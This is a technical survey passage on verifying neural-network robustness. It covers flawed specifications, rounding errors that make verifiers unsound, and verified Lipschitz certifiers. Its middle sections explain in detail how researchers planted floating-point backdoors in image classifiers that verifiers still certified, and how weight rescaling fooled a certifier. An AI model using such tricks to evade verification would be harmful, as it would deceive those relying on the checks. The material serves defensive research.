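Tramèr and colleagues measured how often altering an MNIST image within a set bound changes the digit people see. Their program took a test image, searched the training set for the most similar digit of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and altered the test image towards it within the bound. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand for each distance measure. Forty people then labelled the altered images, mixed with untouched ones. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

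| Change allowed | Altered by | Images that people gave a new label |
|---|---|---|
| about 26 pixels on average, by any amount | program | 55% |
| 0.3 per pixel | program | 21% |
| 0.3 per pixel | hand | 26% |
| 0.4 per pixel | program | 37% |
| 0.4 per pixel | hand | 88% |

They ran these images through a network by Zhang and colleagues (2019) that came with a proof of 87% certified accuracy at ε = 0.4. On the 100 images the program had altered by up to 0.4, the network gave the original test label 96% of the time but agreed with the people only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the handmade images it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proof was mathematically correct, but its specification treated the original label as right for every image within 0.4 of the original, including images that people labelled differently.

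Training for robustness seems to make this worse. On the successful alterations at 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with the people in 33% of cases, while a network trained to resist changes of 0.3 never agreed with them. The samples are small, but networks trained against larger bounds consistently agreed with people less often on the altered digits, and even a network trained at 0.2 did worse than one with no defence. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits as well helped, though networks trained against large changes still did worse than the ordinary one.

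An ε of 0.4 is probably too large for MNIST. A smaller ε reduces the number of false guarantees, but it also leaves out more changes that ought to be harmless, such as the one-pixel shift, which has a distance of 1. Looking for a better distance doesn't help either. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance under which every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. With such a distance and one labelled example per class, anyone could classify a new image correctly by picking the nearest example. Defining a "small" change therefore requires the same specification that is missing for the word "pedestrian".

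The evidence for photographs is thinner. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only vision task on which anyone had trained networks to resist substantial changes, but they also give examples of the mismatch in photographs. In one, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple is a change of 19 in L₂, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. They also cite work in which a change of 16/255 per pixel made a cat look like a shower-curtain print, and both "cat" and "shower curtain" are legitimate labels in that collection.

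### A boundary has to lie somewhere

As the previous section showed, only a classifier that gives every image the same class is robust at every image. Jacobsen and colleagues use this constant classifier as their extreme case because it misses every change in the true class.

A film of someone stepping out from behind a van can be slowed down until neighbouring frames are almost identical. The right answer for a pedestrian detector still changes between two of these frames, so the detector should not be robust at either of them. Adding a third answer, "unclear", would not help, because the right answer would then change twice instead of once.

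A classifier can sometimes still be robust at every image that matters. The two spheres are 0.3 apart, and a classifier that compares the full length of the vector with 1.15 is robust at every point of both spheres for any L₂ change below 0.15. Its boundary runs through the empty space between the classes. Photographs of streets probably don't leave such a gap, given how many borderline cases a film like this contains. A useful requirement would demand robustness only at clear cases, but stating it would require a definition of a clear case. The confidence threshold of Athavale and colleagues defines clear cases by the network's own confidence, which is computable but can be high for a wrong answer.

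### Richer specifications

One way to improve on the ε-ball is to replace it with a set of changes that have a meaning. Dreossi and colleagues' definition already allows this, because the admissible inputs and the distance can be anything that one can state precisely. For rotations, the property could be:

for all θ between −10° and 10°: class(rotate(x, θ)) = class(x).

A specification can require the network to give the same answer after any of a set of harmless changes to the image. This set can include rotation, which no ball around the original image could cover. The approach also avoids most invariance errors, since a digit rotated by ten degrees remains the same digit. But somebody has to list the harmless changes and write each one as a function. Dreossi and colleagues point to DeepXplore, a testing tool that alters images by adjusting their brightness or covering part of them. Both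 operations are easy to program, but a change of weather or clothing is much harder to express.

Dolcetti and colleagues distinguish two kinds of fairness. *Group fairness* requires the classes to occur at the same rates in a protected group as in the whole population, and *individual fairness* requires similar people to receive similar outputs. Individual fairness has the same form as global robustness, with similarity between people as the distance, so it also depends on how someone defines "similar". Group fairness needs population statistics, which again come from data.

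Alberti and colleagues criticise the field for still focusing on local robustness, which they attribute partly to its file format. VNN-LIB, the standard language for the yearly competition between network verifiers, was developed around that property. In essence, a VNN-LIB specification gives a range for each input of one network and requires the outputs to stay within certain ranges or in a certain order. It cannot refer to two networks at once, or feed the output of one into another.

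Their platform, CAISAR, accepts specifications in a richer language that it takes over from Why3, an established tool for proving programs correct. A user can write, for example, that two networks f and g with five inputs always produce nearly the same first output:

for all x with every xᵢ between 0 and 1: |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ 0.125.

An engineer who compresses a network f into a smaller network g might want to prove that their outputs differ by at most 0.125. Existing verifiers accept only one network, so CAISAR builds a new one that contains both f and g and subtracts their outputs. The verifier then only has to show that the new network's output stays between −0.125 and 0.125. The same technique works for chains of networks and for arithmetic on the inputs, such as converting physical units into the scaled numbers that a network takes as input.

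A property that can be stated may still not be provable in practice. For the comparison of f and g, every verifier that Alberti and colleagues tried ran out of time. For a chain of two networks, two verifiers ran out of time after an hour and a third failed to prove the property, probably because it had found a counterexample. When the conversion of units was made part of the network, the verifier PyRAT ran out of time on eight of ten standard properties of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, up from four in the original form.

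CAISAR's language could express the pedestrian specification at the start of this section if somebody supplied the condition on x. Its examples instead relate networks to each other or to a labelled dataset, but two networks can give the same output for every input and both be wrong. The condition is easiest to supply when the inputs are already physical quantities. In ACAS Xu, for example, an expert can state what the network should advise in terms of distances and speeds.

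## Proofs over real numbers and networks that run in floating point

Most tools that prove robustness treat a network as a function on the real numbers, where every sum and product is exact. The deployed network almost always computes in floating point, which rounds after nearly every operation. It is therefore a slightly different function, and it can assign an input a different class from the one the proof guarantees.

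### Rounding and the order of additions

A floating-point number is a whole number of limited length, the significand, times a power of two. In double precision (64 bits) the significand has 53 binary digits. In single precision (32 bits), the usual default in machine-learning libraries, it has 24. Because the number of digits is fixed, the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. Just above 1, the gap in double precision is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. Just above 2⁵³ it is 2, so 2⁵³ + 1 does not exist in this format, and the processor rounds it to 2⁵³. Working from left to right, it therefore gets

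2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0
2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1

although both sums are exactly 1 on paper. In single precision the same thing happens at 2²⁴, about 16.8 million, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double.

The loop in `classify` adds one product at a time, so the order of its additions is fixed. Software for large networks often leaves the order open. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among many units and then combines the partial sums, and the grouping can depend on the hardware, the library and the number of images in a batch. There are 34,459,425 ways to add up ten numbers two at a time, counting a + b and b + a as the same.

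Rounding can break a property that holds over the real numbers. The activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), always increases with x over the real numbers, but not in the 32-bit C version included in NeuroCodeBench 2.0, the benchmark on which Manino and colleagues tested software verifiers. For x = 15, the result is 15/16, or 0.9375. For x ≈ 15.00000286, the denominator should be 16.00000286, but this lies halfway between two representable numbers, and the processor rounds it up to about 16.00000381. The denominator has therefore grown by a larger proportion than the numerator, and the result falls to 0.93749994.

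An error of this size matters only if it changes a classification that a verifier has certified as stable. This can happen for several reasons, which need different remedies. The verifier may make rounding errors in its own calculation, it may assume a different precision from the one the network runs in, or the hardware may add numbers in an order that the verifier does not account for.

### Two early attacks

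Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a verifier meant to be both sound and complete. MIPVerify frames robustness as an optimisation problem, uses a solver to find the smallest margin for any allowed image, and classifies the network as robust if that margin is positive. The solver works in double precision, while the networks in this attack ran in single precision.

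Jia and Rinard took a test image that had passed MIPVerify's robustness check and darkened it until it only just passed. They then used MIPVerify to find the allowed image with the smallest margin, which was now barely above zero. Finally, they made random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to small patches of that image and kept the ones that lowered the margin in the running network. At this scale, no ReLU switches on or off, but accumulated rounding makes the network's output fluctuate irregularly, so enough tries can push it across the decision boundary.

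They used 32 images of digits and 32 small colour photographs, and tested each with five PyTorch implementations of convolution, a network operation. In 82 of these 320 cases, they found an altered image that the network classified differently, although MIPVerify had ruled this out. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors than the others, did worst, failing in 32 of its 64 cases.

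This search failed against CROWN, an incomplete verifier that uses wider bounds than necessary. CROWN had proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digits but did not prove it for any of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard then designed a network specifically against CROWN. When no ReLU between successive layers can switch off, verifiers often save time by multiplying the layers' weights together in advance, which rounds differently from running the layers one by one. Their network contains a neuron whose input, in exact arithmetic, reaches zero but never exceeds it, and the competing class has a constant score of 10⁻⁷. CROWN reported that the network was robust, but in all five implementations Jia and Rinard found an allowed input for which rounding switched the neuron on and changed the class.

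In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) also designed their own network, but they exploited rounding inside the verifier. They built a neuron whose largest possible value is ω − ω + 1, where ω is above 2⁵³. The network adds the 1 last and gets 1. The solver behind MIPVerify performs the operations in a different order, loses the 1 to rounding and treats the neuron as always 0.

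They used this neuron as the switch for a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a chosen input triggers, in a classifier for MNIST digits. If the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the classifier gives every digit the next label, so a 3 becomes a 4. That pixel is black in every MNIST image, so ordinary tests never trigger the backdoor. But an attacker can brighten it while staying well within the bound of 0.1 that MIPVerify was checking. An attack therefore exists for every test image, but MIPVerify reported attacks for only 4.38% of them, the same figure as for the classifier without the backdoor.

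A verifier with exact arithmetic would have found this backdoor, because the running network matches its real-number model and only the verifier miscalculates. Exact arithmetic would not have been enough against Jia and Rinard's attack, because the classification of a darkened image can be robust over the real numbers by a tiny margin and still change in single precision.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

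Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define two kinds of soundness. A verifier has *theoretical soundness* if whatever it declares proved is true of the network computed with exact real numbers. It has *practical soundness* if this is true of the network as it runs on actual hardware. Since the order of additions may vary from run to run, they describe the deployed network's output for an input x as a set r(x), which contains every result that can occur. Local robustness then becomes:

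for all representable x′ with distance(x, x′) ≤ ε, and all z in r(x′): the scores z give the class of x.

A sum of constants is enough to prove that common methods for achieving theoretical soundness do not achieve practical soundness. The simplest of these methods, interval arithmetic, computes a lower and an upper bound for every quantity in the network. To allow for its own rounding errors, the verifier rounds each lower bound down and each upper bound up. For any order of additions, the final interval contains both the exact sum and the floating-point result of adding in that order, but it may not contain the floating-point result of adding in a different order.

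In 64-bit floating point, the sum of 1, 1 and 2⁵³ depends on the order of addition. A verifier that adds 1 + 1 first gets 2⁵³ + 2 without any rounding, so its lower and upper bounds are both exactly that number. A machine that starts with 2⁵³ loses each 1 to rounding and returns 2⁵³, which is outside the verifier's bounds. Some tools use more elaborate bounds, but for a plain sum these also reduce to intervals. For tools that add an extra allowance for rounding, Szász and colleagues use nine 1s instead of two, and the result still falls outside the bounds.

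The verifier could instead look for the order of addition that gives the lowest result and use that result as the lower bound. No simple rule finds that order. For 2⁵³ and three copies of 1.25, adding the largest number first gives 2⁵³ + 6, while adding it last gives 2⁵³ + 4. Szász and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that finding the lowest result is NP-hard in general.

### Networks that detect where they run

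To test existing tools, Szász and colleagues put backdoors into an MNIST classifier that Wong and Kolter had trained to resist changes of 0.1 per pixel. Unlike the earlier backdoor, these depend only on the machine running the network, not on the image. Each relies on a neuron that adds constants. When the backdoor is active, the network shifts its labels as before, and accuracy on the test digits drops from 98.11% to 0.11%.

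One such neuron computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ and so distinguishes single precision from double. Three others detect the order of additions. The hardest to catch, Order3, adds 512 ones, then a number ω so large that ω + 1 rounds back to ω, and then −ω. Adding from left to right gives 512. If ω comes first, rounding removes all the ones and the result is 0, which activates the backdoor.

The researchers ran the three order-detecting networks in eight settings, combining two software libraries, a CPU or GPU, and batches of one or ten images. They then gave these networks and the precision-detecting ones to eight verifiers, some in several configurations, with 100 test images each.

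| Backdoor responds to | Settings that activated it | Verifier configurations that found it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | any with the chosen precision | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions (Order1) | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions (Order2) | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order of additions (Order3) | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

Changing the batch size alone could change a network's accuracy. With PyTorch on a GPU, the Order1 network was 0.11% accurate when it received one image at a time and 98.11% accurate when it received ten at a time.

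The verifiers usually missed a backdoor completely. For Order3, most of them certified the network as robust on 96 or 97 of the 100 images, about as many as without the backdoor. The successes also offer limited reassurance. MIPVerify and another tool, MN-BaB, found Order1 because their arithmetic happened to activate it. The four configurations that found Order2 all belong to one framework, ERAN, and Szász and colleagues attribute this to wider intervals or a lucky order of operations.

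The precision result is the most damaging, since networks are commonly trained or verified in one precision and deployed in another. Running the verifier in single precision is not enough to fix this, because a version of the verifier β-CROWN that did so missed a backdoor that was active only in double precision. Order3 is weaker evidence of danger, because no setting the researchers tried activated it. They argue that nobody can reliably list the orders a complex system may use, so a practically sound verifier must account for all of them. This requirement is very demanding, but fair for a tool that is supposed to give a proof.

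### Errors met by chance and errors planted in the weights

All the backdoors require someone to choose the weights. In a normally trained network, rounding errors are usually far too small to matter. With weight file B, for example, rounding cannot alter the class of the grey image under any allowed change to the image, so the proof of robustness over real numbers and the proof about the code together guarantee that the program is robust on that image when it runs.

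Jia and Rinard's attack on a fixed network supports this. Their random search succeeded every time the margin in the running network was below 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ and never when it was above 3.2 × 10⁻⁴. They had to adjust the brightness of each image to get that close to the boundary, and an ordinary photograph would rarely be that close by chance. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found a similar contrast with another kind of tool. On normally trained models he found false guarantees only for minuscule perturbation bounds, but with manipulated weights he found them for ordinary test images at the usual bounds.

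An attacker who can read the code but not change the weights therefore gains little from rounding. But an attacker who supplies the network can design its weights around the verifier's weaknesses. This is a risk for a company that downloads a network from an untrusted source and uses a verifier to decide whether to accept it. Zombori and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a certification authority verifies a network that its developer has submitted.

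A correctness proof for the inference code also covers malicious weight files, although a precondition that limits the weights, like the one for `classify`, excludes the crudest of them. But in a deeper network, an attacker can build up a large number gradually. Zombori and colleagues spread ω over 20 or 50 layers, and with 50 layers a typical weight needs to be only about 2. MIPVerify still gave wrong results for the disguised networks more than 90% of the time, regardless of settings. Szász and colleagues say the basic form of their own backdoors is easy to spot because of its large weights, and suggest disguising them the same way.

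### Quantized networks

Many phones and embedded devices avoid floating point during inference by *quantizing* the network. They replace its weights and intermediate values with small integers, often of 8 bits, that represent multiples of a fixed step such as 1/16. In this fixed-point arithmetic, addition is exact as long as the result fits in the available bits, so the order of additions no longer matters. But quantizing a network changes the function it computes, which may also change its robustness.

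Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2019), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, show that robustness need not rise or fall steadily with the number of bits. Even a single rounded number can go down and then up again as digits are added. If ties round up, 5/16, or 0.3125, rounds to 0.5 with one binary digit after the point, to 0.25 with two and to 0.375 with three.

Their example is a network of seven neurons with a single input. The input is 1.5, and an attacker may change it by up to 1. With one or three binary digits after the point, no allowed change alters the class, but with two digits, changing the input to 2.5 does. For an input of 4.5 and changes of up to 2, only the two-digit network is robust. In this example, three digits are enough to reproduce the exact real-number values. A perfect verifier for real-number networks would therefore wrongly report the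 two-digit network as robust at 1.5 and vulnerable at 4.5.

Similar errors occurred on a digit classifier with 890 neurons, quantized to between 6 and 10 bits. Reluplex, a verifier for real-number networks, gave wrong results for the quantized versions, more often when there were fewer bits. Acceptable robustness also required more bits than acceptable test accuracy did. A developer who picks the smallest format that still classifies test images well may therefore lose robustness without noticing.

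To get correct answers, Giacobbe and colleagues translated every whole-number operation of the quantized network into a logical formula about its bits and gave the formula to an automatic solver. They arranged the long sums in the formula as a balanced tree, and the solver then took a median of 3 hours and 41 minutes, and up to 16 hours, to find an attack. When the sums were written as one long chain instead, the solver ran out of time on every instance above 6 bits.

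In theory, verifying a quantized network need not be harder than verifying one over the real numbers. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, prove that the problem remains NP-complete when the conditions on inputs and outputs are linear, as they are for robustness in L∞. An earlier result by Henzinger and colleagues had suggested a higher class, PSPACE, but Alsmann and colleagues point out that it was only a lower bound and concerned a richer specification language, which can refer to individual bits. They attribute the extra difficulty to that language, not to quantization. However, their theorem is about the worst case and does not make the solver in the previous example any faster.

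### What the remedies cost

The easiest approach is to leave a safety margin, for example by verifying a network for ε = 0.1 and claiming robustness only for 0.09999. Jia and Rinard reject this because there is no proof that the margin is large enough, and an attacker who controls the weights can enlarge the rounding errors. Zombori and colleagues propose changing every weight at random by about one part in a billion before verification. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 98.11%. In about half of all cases, the change permanently disabled their backdoor. When it did not, MIPVerify found the backdoor on 98.3% of the test images. This method adds almost no work, but it only defends against that particular attack.

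A verifier can avoid rounding errors of its own by calculating with exact fractions. Jia and Rinard doubt that this would be fast enough, and the result would apply only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic, which no deep-learning library they knew of provided. Rounding the bounds outward, as in interval arithmetic, is more practical. It can also cover the network's rounding errors if the verifier accounts for how the network computes, but the guarantee may no longer hold if an engineer later switches to Winograd convolution or a shorter number format. Allowing for rounding can also make the bounds too loose for a proof to succeed. Murray reports that at 32 bits one such verifier, GPUPoly, lost most of its guarantees on most of his models for this reason.

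Fixed-point deployment makes the order of additions irrelevant and lets the verifier reproduce the network's calculation exactly. Jia and Rinard describe a way to get the same benefit on floating-point hardware. If all weights and intermediate values are multiples of 1/16, every product is a multiple of 1/256, and so is every exact sum. As long as the total rounding error is below 1/512, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of 1/256 restores the exact result, whatever order the machine used. Restricting the values this way makes the network coarser, so its accuracy and robustness have to be established again, and a proof for the network at 8 bits does not apply to the same network at 6.

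The remaining option is to keep floating point and fix the order of additions. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are practically sound if the machine always adds in the same order and the verifier follows that order with the machine's precision and rounding rules. This requires no new mathematics, but parallel hardware can no longer regroup sums for speed. The verifier also needs a complete description of the calculation, including the batch size if it affects the grouping. After a library update or a move to a different GPU, somebody has to either check that the order is still the same or repeat the proof.

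## Software verification applied to network code and to robustness certifiers

A network written in C specifies the numeric precision and the order of additions, so a proof about the C program would account for rounding automatically. General-purpose software verifiers already reason about C at this level of detail and accept robustness assertions like the one for `classify`.

The eight tools that Manino and colleagues tested solved only about a tenth of the tasks on average. Conventional verification has contributed more when researchers have applied it to a much smaller program that checks a network's answers.

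### General verifiers on network code

NeuroCodeBench 2.0 is a benchmark of 912 programs, each containing one assertion. The assertion holds in 450 of the programs and fails for some input in the other 462. Its networks have up to 170,000 parameters (weights and added constants).

To grade the verdicts, Manino and colleagues needed to know the correct ones. For the simplest functions, they tried every possible 32-bit input. They ran each small network with one input on all of the roughly two billion representable numbers between −2 and 3.

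Exhaustive testing is impossible with many inputs, so other tasks were built around a known answer. One category turns logical formulas into ReLU networks so that the assertion fails exactly when some choice of true and false satisfies the formula. Each unsatisfiable formula starts from the contradiction "x₁ and not x₁" and grows by repeatedly replacing a condition c with the two conditions "c or x₂" and "c or not x₂", with different variables in place of x₂. Together, the two conditions are equivalent to c, so the formula remains a contradiction. For a satisfiable formula, the truth values are chosen first, and only conditions that agree with them are added.

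Another category, close to local robustness, uses 18 networks designed so that the output never changes by more than the input does, measured in L₂. If each of k inputs moves by at most 0.1, the output can rise by at most 0.1√k, so an assertion with this limit or a looser one holds.

The remaining 331 tasks come from the yearly competition between network verifiers. When the competition had produced a counterexample, Manino and colleagues ran it through the C code and dropped two tasks in which it no longer violated the assertion. For 125 tasks without a counterexample, they had to trust verifiers that assume real arithmetic, so rounding may have made some of these labels wrong.

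| Tool | Correct proofs | Violations correctly found | False alarms | Wrong proofs | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 18 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 27 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

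CBMC solved the most tasks, but a quarter of its verdicts were wrong. ESBMC produced the most proofs and made no errors. Manino and colleagues help develop ESBMC, but they ran every tool in the version submitted to the 2024 software verification competition.

Many of the failures involve C's mathematical library. In 180 tasks, the program calls functions such as exp or tanh without including their code. Several tools stop when they reach such a call. CBMC usually assumes that the call can return any number, or any number in a plausible range, so it reports violations that the real function could never cause. When Manino and colleagues added C code for the missing functions, CBMC's false alarms fell from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5. But the added code also gave the tools more to analyse. ESBMC solved fewer tasks, and PeSCo's wrong proofs rose from 10 to 27.

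CBMC raised 24 false alarms on the networks built from logical formulas, which use only ReLU, so missing functions do not explain every error. Running the program on CBMC's supposed counterexamples did not violate the assertion.

The other obstacle is network size. The average tool solved 42% of the tasks with a single small layer, but less than 10% in every category with whole networks. CBMC solved 80 of the 331 competition tasks, and no other tool solved any. On the networks with a guaranteed limit on output changes, ESBMC solved 16 of 108 tasks. Ten of those 16 had layers only four neurons wide. On wider networks, ESBMC found some counterexamples but never completed a proof. A four-wide network in this category has fewer than 80 parameters, so the largest network here for which ESBMC completed a proof was about one two-thousandth the size of the largest in the collection.

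Manino and colleagues also ran the competition versions of ESBMC from 2018 to 2026 on the same tasks:

| Version | Correct verdicts | False alarms | Wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 110 | 73 | 10 |
| 2021 | 211 | 81 | 34 |
| 2022 | 421 | 81 | 234 |
| 2023 | 436 | 85 | 210 |
| 2024 | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 231 | 0 | 10 |
| 2026 | 114 | 0 | 0 |

The apparent leap in 2022 came from a faulty implementation of k-induction, a technique for extending a bounded search to runs of any length. Nobody noticed the fault until the first version of NeuroCodeBench appeared. In the 2023 version, 210 of the 555 programs that ESBMC declared correct were faulty, so more than a third of its proofs about network code were wrong. Developers of other tools also fixed many errors before the 2024 competition, which included the first version of NeuroCodeBench. Version 2.0, introduced in the 2026 competition,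 had a smaller effect. The tools have become more trustworthy on network code, but they still cannot handle networks of a useful size.

### A small program that checks each answer

A software verifier has to follow every possible value through the whole network. A *robustness certifier* is a program that instead checks whether the network's answer for a single input is provably stable within ε. It can be short enough for a person to prove correct once, and it can then handle new weights and images by calculation. The camera designers in the earlier example need such a program because they cannot list their images in advance.

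Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, wrote a robustness certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They followed a design that Klas Leino, Zifan Wang and Matt Fredrikson published in 2021. The design relies on *Lipschitz constants*, upper limits on how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. For each pair of classes, the certifier computes a limit L on how fast the margin between them can change as the input moves, measured in L₂ distance. An image keeps its class under any change of size up to ε if its margin over every other class is greater than ε times that pair's L.

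For the linear classifier `classify`, L is the Euclidean length of the weight vector, which is 0.316 for weight file A and 0.224 for file B. The grey image scores 0.2 with either file. At ε = 0.7, εL is 0.22 for file A and 0.16 for file B, so the certifier should accept the answer with file B and refuse it with file A. Refusing it is correct because a change of length 0.7, spread evenly over all 1,000 pixels, lowers the score with file A to about −0.02.

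### Three flaws in an unverified certifier

Tobler and colleagues examined the code that Leino's group released for this design and found three ways to make it certify answers that were not robust.

The most damaging flaw is in the calculation of L. For each layer, the code estimates the most that the layer can stretch a vector. It repeatedly multiplies a trial vector by the layer's matrix and its transpose, which turns the vector towards the direction of greatest stretch, and rescales it to length 1 after each round. To avoid dividing by zero, it divides by the length plus 10⁻⁹. This makes no practical difference to an ordinary vector, but if the layer's weights are so small that the length is well below 10⁻⁹, each round shrinks the vector and the estimate comes out too low.

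An attacker can create this situation without changing what the network does. Halving all the weights in one layer and doubling those in the next leaves the output the same, because 2 × ReLU(z/2) = ReLU(z). Tobler and colleagues did this repeatedly to the last two layers of an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy. Leino's code then reported a *verified robust accuracy*, another name for certified accuracy, of 98.42% at ε = 1.58. But Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, and the code had certified all 8,682. An L₂ change of 1.58 is equivalent to changing every pixel by 0.056, about as much as Szegedy and colleagues needed to fool an ordinary network in 2013.

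The code also mishandles ties. For every class except the winner, it calculates the highest score the class could reach relative to the winner's within ε, and it refuses to certify if any of these is high enough to change the answer. But when it excludes the winner, it also excludes every class tied with it. If all scores are equal, no classes are left to check, and the code certifies the answer for any ε. Such an input lies on the boundary between classes, where the smallest change can alter the answer. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that makes every score zero, and Tobler and colleagues confirmed that this works on three image classifiers.

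Finally, rounding can make the code calculate L as 0. This happened with a toy network whose two weights were about 10⁻³⁸ and −10⁻³⁸. The code then certified every answer for every ε, although the network changes its answer when the input changes sign.

### What the verified certifier guarantees

Translated into the notation of the earlier examples, the theorem about the certifier is:

{ L holds a valid limit for every pair of classes of the network N, and y = N(x) }
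ok ← certify(y, ε, L)
{ if ok is true, then class(N(x′)) = class(N(x)) for every x′ with distance(x, x′) ≤ ε }

The function goes through the other classes and returns false as soon as the winner's margin over one of them is at most εL. If it returns true, every margin at x is greater than εL. Moving from x to x′ changes each margin by at most L times the distance, which is at most εL, so every margin stays positive at x′ and the predicted class does not change.

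A separate part of the program computes the limits, and Tobler and colleagues proved that they are valid. For two given classes, it starts at the last layer, where each score is a weighted sum of the incoming values. The margin is therefore also a weighted sum, whose weights are the differences between the two classes' weights, and the length of this vector of differences is a valid limit for the last layer. The program then moves back through the network one layer at a time, multiplying the limit by the most that each layer can stretch a vector. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so it needs no extra factor. The loop invariant is that the current limit is valid for the part of the network from the current layer onwards, so once the loop has processed the first layer, the limit is valid for the whole network.

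Leino's method for finding the stretch factor would not have allowed this proof even without the bug, because it approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives an estimate that is too low. Tobler and colleagues instead use *Gram iteration*, which approaches from above. It uses an upper limit that is easy to compute, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. Multiplying the transposed matrix by the matrix squares the stretch factor. After ten such steps, the program computes the easy limit for the resulting matrix and takes ten square roots. If that limit is ten times too high, the final value is only 0.2% too high. The program calculates with exact fractions and rounds each square root up, so rounding cannot push a limit below the true value.

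Like the correctness theorem for `classify`, the theorem holds for every weight file, but it also guarantees robustness whenever the certifier returns true. It can do so because the certifier computes L from the weights and does not have to certify robustness. A certifier that never certified robustness would also satisfy the specification, so the proof alone does not show that the program is useful. Tobler and colleagues tested it on three networks they had trained to have small Lipschitz constants. Fashion MNIST consists of small grey pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs.

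| Test images | ε in L₂ | Accuracy | Certified | Certified and correct | Time to compute L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.74% | 95.40% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1% | 83.65% | 79.54% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 46.12% | 35.95% | 19 hours |

The limits need to be computed only once per network, and checking an answer then takes about 8 milliseconds. The verified certifier accepted at most 0.3 percentage points fewer images than Leino's code on the same networks, so the proof made it only slightly less useful. However, the certifier covers only small changes to an image. An ε of 0.3 on MNIST allows a change of only about 0.011 per pixel if the attacker spreads it evenly over the whole image.

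Such a proof supports a claim of robustness only if robustness is part of the specification. A proof of memory safety for Leino's code would have missed all three flaws, because none of them involves an invalid memory access. A proof of functional correctness would have caught the mishandled ties if its specification had described the check correctly. But if that specification had defined L as the result of a fixed number of rounds of Leino's method, a program could have satisfied it and still used limits that were too low. Tobler and colleagues put robustness in the postcondition, so their proof has to cover every step from the weights to the verdict.

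A certified answer can still be wrong, as 1,017 of the 4,612 on CIFAR-10 were.

The theorem also depends on assumptions. Tobler and colleagues assumed a few standard facts about matrices in Dafny without proving them. Their specification covers only ReLU networks without *biases*, the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums, though they expect biases to be easy to include. The most important assumption is y = N(x), where N is the network in exact real arithmetic. The certifier calculates exactly, but the network that supplies its scores runs in floating point. Those scores therefore differ slightly from N(x), and the scores for an altered image would also differ slightly from their exact values.

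### False certificates from rounding in the network

A Lipschitz limit usually overestimates how fast the margin changes, which may leave enough room for rounding errors. Murray tested this by running the same three networks in single precision, and found false certificates only for ε between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶.

He then looked for false certificates that would matter to a user. For every certified test image, a program searched for another image within the usual ε that the running network classified differently. Both images had to use the 256 brightness levels of ordinary image files. The program found no such image for any of the three networks. It could have missed one, but the result is plausible because the rounding errors in these networks are tiny and most certified images have margin to spare.

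An attacker who controls the weights can enlarge the rounding errors. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, and gave the output layer biases that almost exactly cancel the effect in real arithmetic. Biases do not affect Lipschitz constants, so the certifier's limits stay the same. But neighbouring single-precision numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so a value such as 1,000,000.3 becomes 1,000,000.3125. These errors remain after the output layer subtracts the large constant. Murray's change made the rounding errors in the scores about a million times larger.

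The altered network looked normal, with accuracy falling only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier certified the network's answers for 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3, and Murray's search refuted 24 of these certificates. With similar changes to the other two networks, the search refuted 204 certificates on Fashion MNIST (2.5% of those issued) and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9%). There may be more false certificates, because the search does not find every counterexample.

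Tobler and colleagues' theorem does not cover these altered networks, both because they have biases and because they round. The rounding causes the false certificates. Biases alone would not, since the check is also valid for networks with biases in real arithmetic.

### A separate allowance for rounding

A larger Lipschitz constant would not solve the problem. Two inputs can be arbitrarily close and still produce outputs that differ by a whole rounding step, so no fixed limit per unit of change covers a network in floating point. Murray therefore keeps L for the network in real arithmetic and adds a separate limit on how far rounding can move the margin. With E(x) for that limit at the original image and E(ball) for the limit that covers all images within ε, the argument has three steps:

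exact margin at x ≥ computed margin at x − E(x)
exact margin at x′ ≥ exact margin at x − εL
computed margin at x′ ≥ exact margin at x′ − E(ball)

If the computed margin at x is greater than εL + E(x) + E(ball), the computed margin at x′ is positive, so the running network gives x′ the same class as x.

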